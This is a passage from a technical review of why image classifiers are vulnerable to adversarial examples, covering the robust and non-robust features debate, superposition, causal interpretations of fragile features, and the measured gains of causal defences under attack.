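| Modified, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, straight-line distance 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, straight-line distance 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack worked almost as well as the original on the network it targeted, but its adversarial examples hardly ever transferred to other networks. A network trained on those examples learned little beyond the misleading visible rule.

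The 2.5% is a little hard to interpret. The extra term rewards changes that make the other networks more confident in the correct class, so the attack may add fragile features of that class to the image. With fixed targets, those features would reinforce the misleading rule and push accuracy below chance. Crawford and colleagues reduced this problem by using random targets, which make features of the original class nearly unrelated to the label. Accuracy fell from 62.0% with ordinary attacks to 11.3%, close to chance, with the modified ones. The modified perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that helps a new network recognise the target class.

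Crawford and colleagues also tested whether these perturbations still worked after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. After these changes, 95% of the pictures altered by an ordinary attack kept their target label. Only 4% of those altered by the modified attack did, and 86% went back to the label of the original picture.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that Nakkiran had found real bugs, which their thesis allows. They also pointed out that the perturbations that failed to transfer between models were the same ones that failed to teach a new model to classify ordinary images, which fits their account of transfer. Nakkiran's experiment shows that bugs exist for nearly every image, but an attacker has to search for them deliberately, because plain PGD mostly finds perturbations that use predictive features.

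### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (every value +1) or all black (every value −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. 10% of the pictures are mislabeled. The darkest possible value in a white picture is 0.9, so a classifier that uses average brightness would withstand any change of less than 0.9 per value.

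Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test picture.

The network became fragile because it had to fit about 1,000 training pictures with wrong labels. Only the noise distinguished a white picture labelled "black" from the other white pictures, so the network had to become extremely sensitive to small differences in noise. It was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, and Nakkiran found that the fragility required both the noise and the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier became fragile in much the same way when it had to fit pictures of pure noise.

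The off-manifold view does not explain this case well either. The noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so no direction is unused. An attack of 0.01 pushes only about 5% of the values outside their natural range, and by no more than 0.01. These adversarial examples come from overfitting, so they are a counterexample to the idea that fragility must come from the data's predictive features. They are weak evidence, however, about networks trained on photographs with mostly correct labels.

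### Whether the definition is empty

Nakkiran declined to use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, calling it vacuous. He argued that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

The squares dataset was built to have no useful, non-robust features, but by the definition it has at least one. Average brightness is a robust feature. We can define a second feature that equals average brightness when every value in the picture lies in the range that the noise allows, and minus average brightness otherwise. The two features are identical on unperturbed pictures, so they are equally useful. But the second is not robust, because about 300 of the 3,072 values in a typical picture lie within 0.01 of the edge of their range, and pushing any one of them over the edge reverses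 the second feature's sign.

The trick also works when the data leave no gaps, as with a bell curve, because the twin can change sign inside very thin strips. Strips 0.00001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart cover 0.1% of the range, so they barely affect the twin's usefulness, yet every point is within about 0.005 of a strip.

So the charge is correct about the definition. The statement that a dataset "has" non-robust features, taken literally, tells us nothing about the dataset.

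The relabelling experiments remain valid because they test something narrower. If a network relied on the brightness twin, attacks on it would produce white pictures with one value slightly out of range, labelled "black". A new network could not learn from those pictures that black squares are dark. In the actual experiments, new networks did learn to recognise natural pictures. The definition therefore needs a further condition, for instance that networks trained separately on the data tend to acquire the feature. Crawford and colleagues come close to this when they write that features depend on how a network processes the input and not only on the dataset. The drawback is that a non-robust feature is then no longer a property of the data alone.

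### Which weakness an attack uses

Crawford and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' predictions. Call this average f̃. They then compared its predictions for the original picture x and the altered picture x′:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\bigl(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\bigr)}{\rho}$$

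Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and ρ is its average over pairs of natural pictures, one from the original class and one from the attacker's target class. A score of 1 means the other networks react to the altered picture as they would to a real change of class. A score near 0 means they barely react, so the attack has exploited an adversarial bug in the network it targeted.

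The measure relies on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same predictive features, so that only a change in those features will move the average. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, with the attacked network's accuracy in brackets. "Sharpness-aware" refers to a training method described below.

| Attack size | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
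|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | 27.8% (79.1%) | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | 16.2% (7.5%) | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 3.8% (0.7%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 0.2% (0.6%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% (1.4%) |

For the ordinary network, bugs account for most successful attacks at 1/255 and almost none at 8/255. The share depends on the cut-off (only 23.1% of the attacks at 1/255 scored below 0.01), but the decline appears regardless of the cut-off. The adversarially trained network shows the same decline at much larger attack sizes. To move its predictive features far enough to succeed, an attack had to change each value by about 13/255 on average, compared with 3/255 for the ordinary network.

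Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low under the most damaging small change to its weights, and adversarial training does the same for changes to the input. When inputs were changed by 1/255, the ordinary network lost about 28 percentage points of accuracy, roughly 18 of them because of bugs. If the sharpness-aware network also started at about 94% accuracy, it lost about 15 points, roughly 4 of them because of bugs. The remaining loss is 10 or 11 points for both networks. The method seems to remove bugs but leave the fragile features alone, and moving those features still took a change of about 3/255.

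Bugs still exist at 8/255, since Nakkiran's modified attack finds them there. The table shows which weakness PGD uses when both are available. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features influence the loss most during training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to use them once the perturbation limit is large enough.

The assumption behind the measure is more questionable. Networks with the same design and training data could share mistakes as well as predictive features, and an attack on a shared mistake would score high. An attack on a real pattern that only one network learned would score low. Crawford and colleagues expect the measure to fail where repeated training runs give very different results, and they regard bugs and features as two ends of a continuum. A high score shows only that the weakness is common to networks of this kind, though a low score is good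 evidence of a bug.

### Features that other learners ignore

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, not only when a network learns from labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. They then trained networks on them in four ways:

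- supervised learning, where the network predicts labels
- contrastive learning, where it learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture
- masked image modelling, where it fills in hidden patches
- diffusion, where it removes noise.

For the three methods without labels, Li and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to what the network had learned. They divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy on the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four results as the feature's usefulness. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134, although non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning alone. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when they had the same design. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to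 one way of learning.

The experiments show that these features are less general than robust ones, but not that they fail to predict the label. A network trained to fill in the hidden parts of barometer photographs will learn about brass cases and glass. The needle's exact position will hardly affect its score, even though it predicts storms. Similarly, a faint pattern spread over a picture of a dog contributes little to redrawing the dog, so a network trained without labels gains little from keeping it, even if it predicts the label. A feature's usefulness depends on the task and the learner, and Li and colleagues' formula for usefulness includes the learning method as one of its inputs.

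Even the low scores are better than guessing, which would score about 0.11 on CIFAR-10 for a method that reaches 90% on the original pictures. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the supervised result beyond everyday photographs with a random-target relabelling test on five sets of medical images. Robust features can leak into random-target data, so this is weaker support than success on a fixed-target test would be.

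Li and colleagues do undermine the idea that non-robust features are part of the world's structure that any competent learner would find. Two learners can both do well on natural photographs while relying on different fragile patterns.

### Fragile cues in unaltered pictures

If adversarial examples depended entirely on leaving the manifold, fragile cues should cause no trouble in natural pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such trouble by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. For one pair of ResNet50 networks, the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of the pictures, as one would expect if fragile features usually help. The reverse was true for 4.3% of the pictures, and across six pairs this figure ranged from 4.3% to 5.0%.

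Zhang and colleagues argue that the ordinary network's reliance on fragile cues caused its errors on these pictures. When they filtered out the finest detail, the network classified 31.8% of them correctly. When they transplanted the fine detail from a misclassified picture into a different one, the network gave the second picture the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the detail causes errors only in combination with the picture it came from. Cropping 2% at the edges fixed about a third of the errors but introduced a similar number in other pictures.

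These results need a baseline because any two networks disagree on some pictures, even two ordinary networks with different starting weights. Zhang and colleagues selected pictures that the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at 0% and any alteration could only raise it. We would also expect the turnover after cropping if many of the pictures lay close to a decision boundary. Still, a lack of training data off the manifold can't explain these errors, because they occur on real photographs.

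### Features that share neurons

A third explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference.

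Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. A natural picture strongly activates only a few features at a time. Three of the others at full strength would add 0.3 to the first feature's reading, and a threshold of 0.5 would filter this out. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. Changing the first feature directly adds only 0.1 to its reading, but changing the other 100 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. The total of 1.1 is well over the threshold.

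*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability, and found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They ran three main experiments.

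The first experiment used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each one is rarely active, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data that varied in how rarely the features were active. Vulnerability was strongly correlated with the number of features per dimension, at about 0.99 for attacks calculated directly from the weights.

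In the second experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained the toy networks adversarially, which made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features they represented. Some of these networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness depends on how the features overlap as well as how much.

The third experiment used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can read the true features of such a network from its weights, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few learned directions at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these directions as clean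 images did.

Only the toy experiments manipulate superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Even there, making features rarer also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is. The ResNet18 experiment changes robustness and measures superposition indirectly, by how easily a layer's activity can be reconstructed. Adversarial training might make that activity easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition.

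*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different answer using a different measure. It counts a network's effective features by how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's directions, so ten directions that share the activity equally count as ten features. Adversarial training roughly doubled the count in some networks on two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the count in early layers and increased it up to fourfold in late ones. Robustness can therefore improve while this measure of superposition rises. Both studies rely on sparse autoencoders, which can split one feature into several or miss some features, so neither count is conclusive.

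### Tests with known overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the measurement problem by using an artificial task. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. Because this rule is exact, they could check whether an altered input still belonged to its original class. The network had to compress the evidence for k classes into a layer with only m numbers.

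If W is the matrix that maps inputs to this layer, and w<sub>j</sub> and w<sub>t</sub> are the directions that the network uses to read off the original and target classes, the most effective small change is

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_t - w_j)$$

The formula implies that the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whenever their directions overlap with w<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>. PGD produced nearly the same change without using the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions score 0). When the layer had two numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

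When the pieces of evidence were independent, each network arranged its overlaps differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98% of the time. These networks shared a weakness because they had compressed the same data in the same way. This is a problem for any measure that treats transfer as a sign of predictive features, including the one Crawford and colleagues use. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations perfectly, because correlated evidence for one class also carries some information about others.

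Stevinson and colleagues then added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, another common design for image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted the side effects of attacks on other classes very well when the layer was two numbers wide (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it was ten wide (0.16). Yet widening the layer hardly protected the networks. Accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 11.5% with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest, while accuracy on clean pictures rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Overlap between class directions shapes the attacks on these networks, but most of the vulnerability remains when the overlap is small. The remaining vulnerability might come from superposition in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it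 is necessary. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that the importance of superposition in deep networks in general is unresolved.

Superposition is mostly compatible with the other two explanations. It describes how a small change to the input becomes a large change inside the network, a mechanism that could be part of either. The features that interfere may be useful ones, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiments. The attack also activates these features in combinations that natural pictures never produce, so Stevinson and colleagues expect the attack to leave the manifold.

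The superposition explanation differs from the feature view on where fragility comes from. In the model with ten thousand weak clues, every highly accurate classifier is fragile. If superposition is the cause, the same feature can be fragile in a network that lacks room to store it separately and robust in one that has room.

The two explanations may also disagree about weight decay. In the off-manifold view's example with leftover weights, weight decay removes the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the dimensions of a vision transformer's activity from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation between overlaps and attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. They take this as a sign that ordinary regularisation can create vulnerability. But the correlation measures how well the overlaps predict the form of an attack, not how often attacks succeed, so a direct test would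 have to compare accuracy under attack at each level of weight decay.

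## When a predictive feature counts as non-causal

Attacks of ordinary size mostly alter patterns that predict the class. Many researchers call these patterns spurious or non-causal simply because they are fragile. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) instead argues that because people do not notice an adversarial change, it presumably affects only "nuisance factors", which do not cause the label. This shows that the altered patterns do not cause people's answers, but it leaves open whether the animal in the photo causes the patterns.

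### Three meanings of "causal feature"

Suppose that dog fur leaves a slight regularity in the pixels of a photograph, too faint for anyone to see, and that a network uses it to recognise dogs. There are three different causal questions to ask about this texture:

1. Does the texture cause the label that a human annotator gives? To find out, edit the texture before the annotator sees the photograph.
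2. Is the texture an effect of what the object is? To find out, photograph a different animal in the same place and light.
3. Does the texture cause the network's answer? To find out, edit the texture and run the network again.

Dogs produce the texture, and it influences the network but not the annotator. A successful attack shows that it influences the network, and its invisibility shows that it does not influence the annotator, but neither shows whether dogs produce it.

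Researchers use "causal" in all three ways. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) treat an image as a cause of its annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) describes pixel patterns in brain scans as "symptoms", because a disease changes the brain and the changed brain produces the patterns. In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) use "causal features" to mean patterns of activity inside a network that lead it to the correct answer even under attack.

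A feature is commonly called non-causal if it predicts the label but changing the feature, with all else fixed, would not change the correct label. Whether a feature meets this definition depends on how the correct label is determined. Castro and colleagues discuss photographs of skin lesions. If the label is a biopsy result, no edit to the photograph can change it, so every feature of the photograph is non-causal, including the visible lesion. But if the label is a dermatologist's verdict from looking at the lesion, the lesion's visible features are causal. A radiologist's report is harder to classify because it may depend on both the scan and blood tests that the scan does not show.

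If the correct label for a photograph is the animal that stood in front of the camera, no feature of the image causes the label, not even a dog's outline. Robust and fragile features are equally non-causal in this sense, so fragility cannot be what makes a feature non-causal. If the correct label is instead whatever an annotator would say, the outline is causal and a texture too faint for the annotator to see is not. But this difference depends on human eyesight, since an annotator with sharper eyes might have used the texture too.

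The data alone may not show which reading is right. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes three ways to produce the same set of labeled handwritten digits. A writer can receive a list of labels and write the digits, so the labels cause the pictures. A writer can choose which digits to write and also record the labels, so the writer's intention causes both the pictures and the labels. Or someone can look at existing pictures and label them, so the pictures cause the labels.

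If pictures cause labels, knowing which pictures are common should reveal little about how people label them, so unlabelled pictures should help little in training. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that many experiments with unlabelled pictures support the opposite view, that labels cause pictures. This evidence is indirect and fairly weak. Castro and colleagues point out that unlabelled data can also help for purely practical reasons, and that well-tuned training on labelled data alone often performs as well.

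### Predicting a cause from its effect

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, call a prediction causal if it goes from cause to effect and anti-causal if it goes from effect to cause. They classify recognising an object from a picture as anti-causal, along with recognising a digit from the strokes that a writer's intention produced.

They expect causal predictions to stay more accurate when conditions change. A mechanism usually works the same way however common its causes are, but inferring a cause from its effect depends on how common the cause is. The barometer from the earlier example reads "low" on 95% of low-pressure days in any season. If pressure is low on 20% of days, a "low" reading means an 83% chance of low pressure. In a stormier season, when pressure is low on half of all days, the same reading means a 95% chance.

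Reversing a mechanism can also magnify small errors. Kilbertus and colleagues mention the function x + sin(x), which is easy to calculate but has no simple formula for its inverse. Near x = π the function is almost flat, so an error of 0.001 in measuring its value (the effect) could become an error of about 0.18 in the inferred x (the cause). Kilbertus and colleagues accept that some mechanisms are as easy to reverse as to run forwards.

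If dogs produce the faint texture, a network that uses it is like a forecaster who uses a barometer. The texture is an effect of the animal and, under normal conditions, good evidence of it. An attacker who edits the texture is like someone who moves the barometer's needle by hand. The edit breaks the link between the animal and the texture that made the texture informative. The network errs because it still relies on the texture after that link is broken, not because the original correlation was a coincidence.

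Kilbertus and colleagues propose checking each guess against a causal model. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render many objects from all angles until one rendering reproduced the picture, then return that object's name. They claim that such a search "cannot be fooled". An ordinary image classifier cannot run this search because it takes a fixed number of steps per picture, but it could suggest which objects to try first.

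The claim requires a perfect renderer and an exact match. A photograph with tiny adversarial changes would probably match no rendering exactly, so the search would return no answer, even though a person could still see the cat. A search that accepted near matches would need a measure of similarity, and an attacker could look for pictures that this measure handles badly. If a cat and a printed photograph of a cat can produce the same pixels, even a perfect search might return the wrong one.

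The direction of prediction is also not enough to explain adversarial examples. People labelled the photographs in CIFAR-10 by looking at them. If the photograph is treated as the cause of its label, a network that predicts the label is predicting an effect from its cause, yet attacks still fool it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* suggests that adversarial examples should be harder to find for a predictor that approximates the causal mechanism, but adds that attacks may still exploit flaws in the approximation.

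### What the attacker breaks

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, give a small model that shows which changes do damage. Suppose y is the severity of an illness, x₁ is a patient's exposure to its cause, x₂ is a thermometer reading, and x₃ is the room temperature, which affects the thermometer but not the illness. In the simplest version,

$$y = x_1 + u_y, \qquad x_2 = y + x_3 + u_2$$

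where x₁, x₃ and the noise terms u<sub>y</sub> and u₂ are independent and have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of y is

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$$

Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a prediction from exposure alone. Now consider three changes that leave the illness as it was:

- Someone raises the thermometer reading by 2. The prediction rises by 1.
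- Someone warms the room by 2. The thermometer reading also rises by 2, the two effects cancel, and the prediction stays the same.
- Someone changes only the record of the room temperature, raising it by 2. The prediction falls by 1.

Warming the room does no harm because every mechanism the predictor relies on still works. The other two changes break one of them. Most pixel attacks also break a mechanism, since an attacker can alter one effect of the object or the lighting without changing the others. Cai and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In their example, a loan applicant whose income changes will also have a different debt-to-income ratio, so an attacker should not be free to change one without the other.

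A more accurate thermometer makes the predictor easier to attack, because the predictor gives more weight to a better symptom. If the variance of the thermometer's noise falls from 1 to 0.01, the best weight on its reading rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and raising the reading by 2 moves the prediction by almost 2 instead of 1.

Cai and colleagues regard a predictor that uses only the causes of y as the most robust. This approach works for the illness, where exposure is a known cause. But if the object causes the pixels, a photograph contains only effects of the object and of its surroundings, so a classifier that did not use effects of the object would have no good evidence left.

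### Robust but spurious, fragile but real

The table sorts features by whether small changes to the pixels can destroy them, and by whether the object or disease produces them.

| | The object or disease produces it | Something else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust to small changes** | The outline of a dog | A road behind a car |
| **Fragile** | A few slightly brighter pixels where a scan shows a lesion; a cat's whiskers | A faint noise pattern from one hospital's scanner |

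Cars usually appear on roads, so a road is good evidence of a car. Cai and colleagues imagine a car in space, which a network relying on the background would mistake for a satellite. A change of 8/255 per pixel value cannot turn a road into a starry sky, so adversarial training does not discourage a network from relying on roads. A network can therefore be very robust to attack while relying on a spurious feature.

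The lesion is the opposite case, because the disease produces it but the feature is non-robust. Suppose the lesion makes three pixels brighter than their surroundings by 6 steps out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can erase it, or draw one in a healthy patient's scan. If the label comes from a biopsy, erasing the lesion leaves the label unchanged, and a network that changes its correct answer makes an error. But if the label is what a radiologist would say about the scan, the erasure may change the correct answer, in which case the altered scan is not an adversarial example.

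Scanner noise can be just as useful for a network's predictions. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) describes medical images as effects of both the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. Suppose 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at another have a disease, and each hospital supplies half of the scans. A network that only recognised the scanner would classify 80% of the patients correctly. If the hospitals exchanged scanners, its accuracy would fall to 20%.

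The experiments that trained networks on altered pictures with wrong labels show that a fragile pattern helps to classify new pictures from the same source. The lesion and the scanner noise would both help in this way, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them. To do that, researchers need pictures in which the disease and the hospital vary independently.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* comes closer by testing networks on medical images corrupted with noise, blur or contrast changes. The table shows average accuracy per class for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, which rely less on fragile features.

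| Images | Ordinary, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarially trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On four of the five datasets, the adversarially trained network did better on corrupted images. The fragile features helped under the original conditions and mostly did harm under new ones. We would expect this if they were spurious, but corruption can also disrupt causal features, since blur would hide a small lesion and added noise could imitate one. Scans from other hospitals would be a better test, and the study recommends testing on independently collected data.

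### Whiskers and other small parts

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many fragile features are small parts of robust ones. A cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose predict the class well but take up few pixels, so an attacker can disturb a network's response to them without visibly changing the whole animal. Springer and colleagues describe such features as entangled with robust features. They contrast them with artifacts, which predict the class in a particular dataset but are unrelated to the animal's visible features.

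To look for entanglement, they repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learn mainly fragile features, but tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to keep only robust features. The networks should do no better than chance on these pictures if fragile features were all artifacts, but should recognise some of the pictures if fragile features were parts of robust ones.

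| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | ImageNet-9 (chance 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed wrong label for each class | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

The ranges cover four versions of the rebuilt pictures, made with networks of different robustness. Leaked robust features cannot inflate the results for fixed labels, which are only just above chance on CIFAR-10 and about twice chance on ImageNet-9, a set of larger pictures in nine classes.

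Leftover fragile features could also explain these scores. Rebuilt pictures probably keep some of these features, as Crawford and colleagues concluded, and a network could use them to beat chance even if fragile and robust features were not linked. The experiment makes entanglement plausible but does not show how common it is.

Zhang and colleagues found a different kind of entanglement when they transplanted fine detail from misread photographs into other pictures. The detail misled the network only in its original picture. As a check, they split the misread photographs into coarse and fine detail and recombined the same parts. The network gave its original wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so the splitting itself did not make the transplants fail. Whether a texture causes the network's answer can therefore depend on the picture it appears in, and the result of an experiment on one picture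 may not hold for another.

If Springer and colleagues are right about whiskers, some fragile features are causal in all three senses. Cats produce whiskers, annotators may use them to recognise cats, and networks respond to them. An adversarial change can leave the whiskers visible to a person while altering the network's response to them. The network would then be measuring a good clue badly.

### Content, style and label

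Zhang, Gong and colleagues represent the origin of adversarial examples with a causal graph. Content C stands for the properties that matter to the task, and style S for everything else that affects the picture X. Content also causes the label Y:

$$Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow X \leftarrow S$$

The attacker computes a perturbation E from the image, the label and the network's parameters, and adds it to the image. In causal terms, the attack is an intervention on the mechanism that produces E. Setting E to zero leaves the data unperturbed.

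Content and style are independent in this graph, but they become associated once the picture is known. Suppose half the animals are black, half the photographs are taken in dim light, and the two are independent. A photograph comes out dark if the animal is black, the light is dim, or both. The animal is then black in two-thirds of dark photographs overall, but in all of those taken in bright light and only half of those taken in dim light.

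Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that networks learn spurious correlations between style and label, and that attacks change these correlations. They conclude that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they focus too much on these correlations.

Relying on this association is not a mistake in itself, though. Judging the colour of an animal's coat requires taking the light into account, just as subtracting the room temperature helped the illness predictor. The graph also cannot show that non-robust features belong to style. Style is assumed to be independent of content, so a texture that differs between dogs and cats must be an effect of content, as a dog's outline is. Zhang, Gong and colleagues drew the graph from general knowledge of how pictures arise, not from data, so they are assuming that features people do not notice belong to style.

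CausalAdv adds a second task to adversarial training, which is to predict the label from an estimate of the style, on both clean and attacked pictures. This is meant to make the association between style and label the same in both. Without the extra task, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training or to TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for a picture and its attacked version.

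### Whether causal defences survive strong attacks

A new defence can appear to work because it makes a particular attack fail, so researchers now often use AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both studies used the WideResNet-34-10 network design.

| Study | Method it builds on | Without the causal addition | With it |
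|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | Ordinary adversarial training | 49.6% | 51.6% |
| Zhang, Gong and colleagues | TRADES | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | Ordinary adversarial training | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | TRADES | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | HELP, a later variant | 50.3% | 51.3% |

The gains remain, but most are only one or two percentage points. Scores for ordinary adversarial training, with no causal addition, differ by 4 points between the two studies, so training details can matter as much as the largest gain in the table. In the CausalAdv study, HE, a method that uses no causal graph, scored 53.7%, almost as much as the best causal version.

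With a smaller network, adding the CausalAdv task to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 83.6% to 80.4%. Zhang, Gong and colleagues also tried an attack designed with knowledge of the extra task. It was hardly more effective than PGD, which is some evidence that the defence does not just hide the network's weaknesses from standard attacks.

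Kim and colleagues use a method from economics. To estimate how education affects earnings, economists need an instrument, which is something that changes education but affects earnings in no other way, such as distance from the nearest college. Kim and colleagues use the change that an attack makes to a network's internal activity as their instrument. They estimate which activity leads to correct answers and train the network to produce more of it.

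A valid instrument must be unrelated to the other influences on the outcome. That is doubtful here, because the attacker computes the change from the picture and its label to make the network's answer wrong. In one check, Kim and colleagues fed only the change into the rest of the network and got an accuracy of 0%. An attack might well produce that result whether or not the instrument was valid.

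Both methods also add to the usual adversarial training. Their results show that the additions help a little, but not that the networks learned how objects produce pictures. The extra training task could help for other reasons, for instance by reducing overfitting.

### Causal and standard generative models

A more direct test is to build causal structure into one model and leave it out of another. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026) did this in *Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness* with generative models, which learn to produce pictures. One type, the variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. In a causal VAE, the numbers represent properties of the scene, and an extra layer lets some of them influence others according to a known causal graph. In a simulated scene, for example, a pendulum's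 angle affects its shadow.

Benhamza and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to pictures of a simulated pendulum and photographs of celebrities' faces, and measured how much the reconstructions changed. The causal graph for the faces included beards.

On the pendulum pictures, the standard models were more robust than two of the causal ones, CausalVAE and DEAR, for most corruptions. A third causal model, SCM-VAE, which allows nonlinear effects, did better than the standard VAE. But on the faces, the causal models were more robust than the standard ones.

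Their theory explains how it could hurt. If one variable influences another, an error in the first spreads to the second. With A as the matrix of causal influences, the causal layer multiplies its input by

$$P = (I - A^{\top})^{-1}$$

and the largest singular value of P is the most that this step can enlarge a disturbance. With no arrows between variables, it is 1. With two variables and one arrow of strength 1, it is about 1.62. Benhamza and colleagues proved a lower bound on how large a disturbance a causal VAE can withstand, and the bound shrinks as this value grows.

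The theory only partly fits the results. The largest singular value was 1.71 for both the pendulum and the faces, yet the causal models did worse on one and better on the other. Benhamza and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the other parts of each model amplify small changes. A model with a low guaranteed minimum is also not necessarily fragile.

The bound covers adversarial changes, but the experiments tested no worst-case attacks, only fixed corruptions of the kind a camera or a poor connection might cause. The score also measures how little the reconstructions change rather than how accurate they are, so a model that ignored its input and always produced the same set of pictures would appear perfectly robust.

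## How worst-case failure coexists with average-case success

Researchers often test a network by adding noise, blur or fog to pictures and counting its errors. An attacker needs only one misclassified picture close to the original. In a space with thousands of dimensions, misclassified pictures can be very rare and still lie close to almost every original, so a network can do well in these tests and still fail under attack.

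### Noise and a flat boundary

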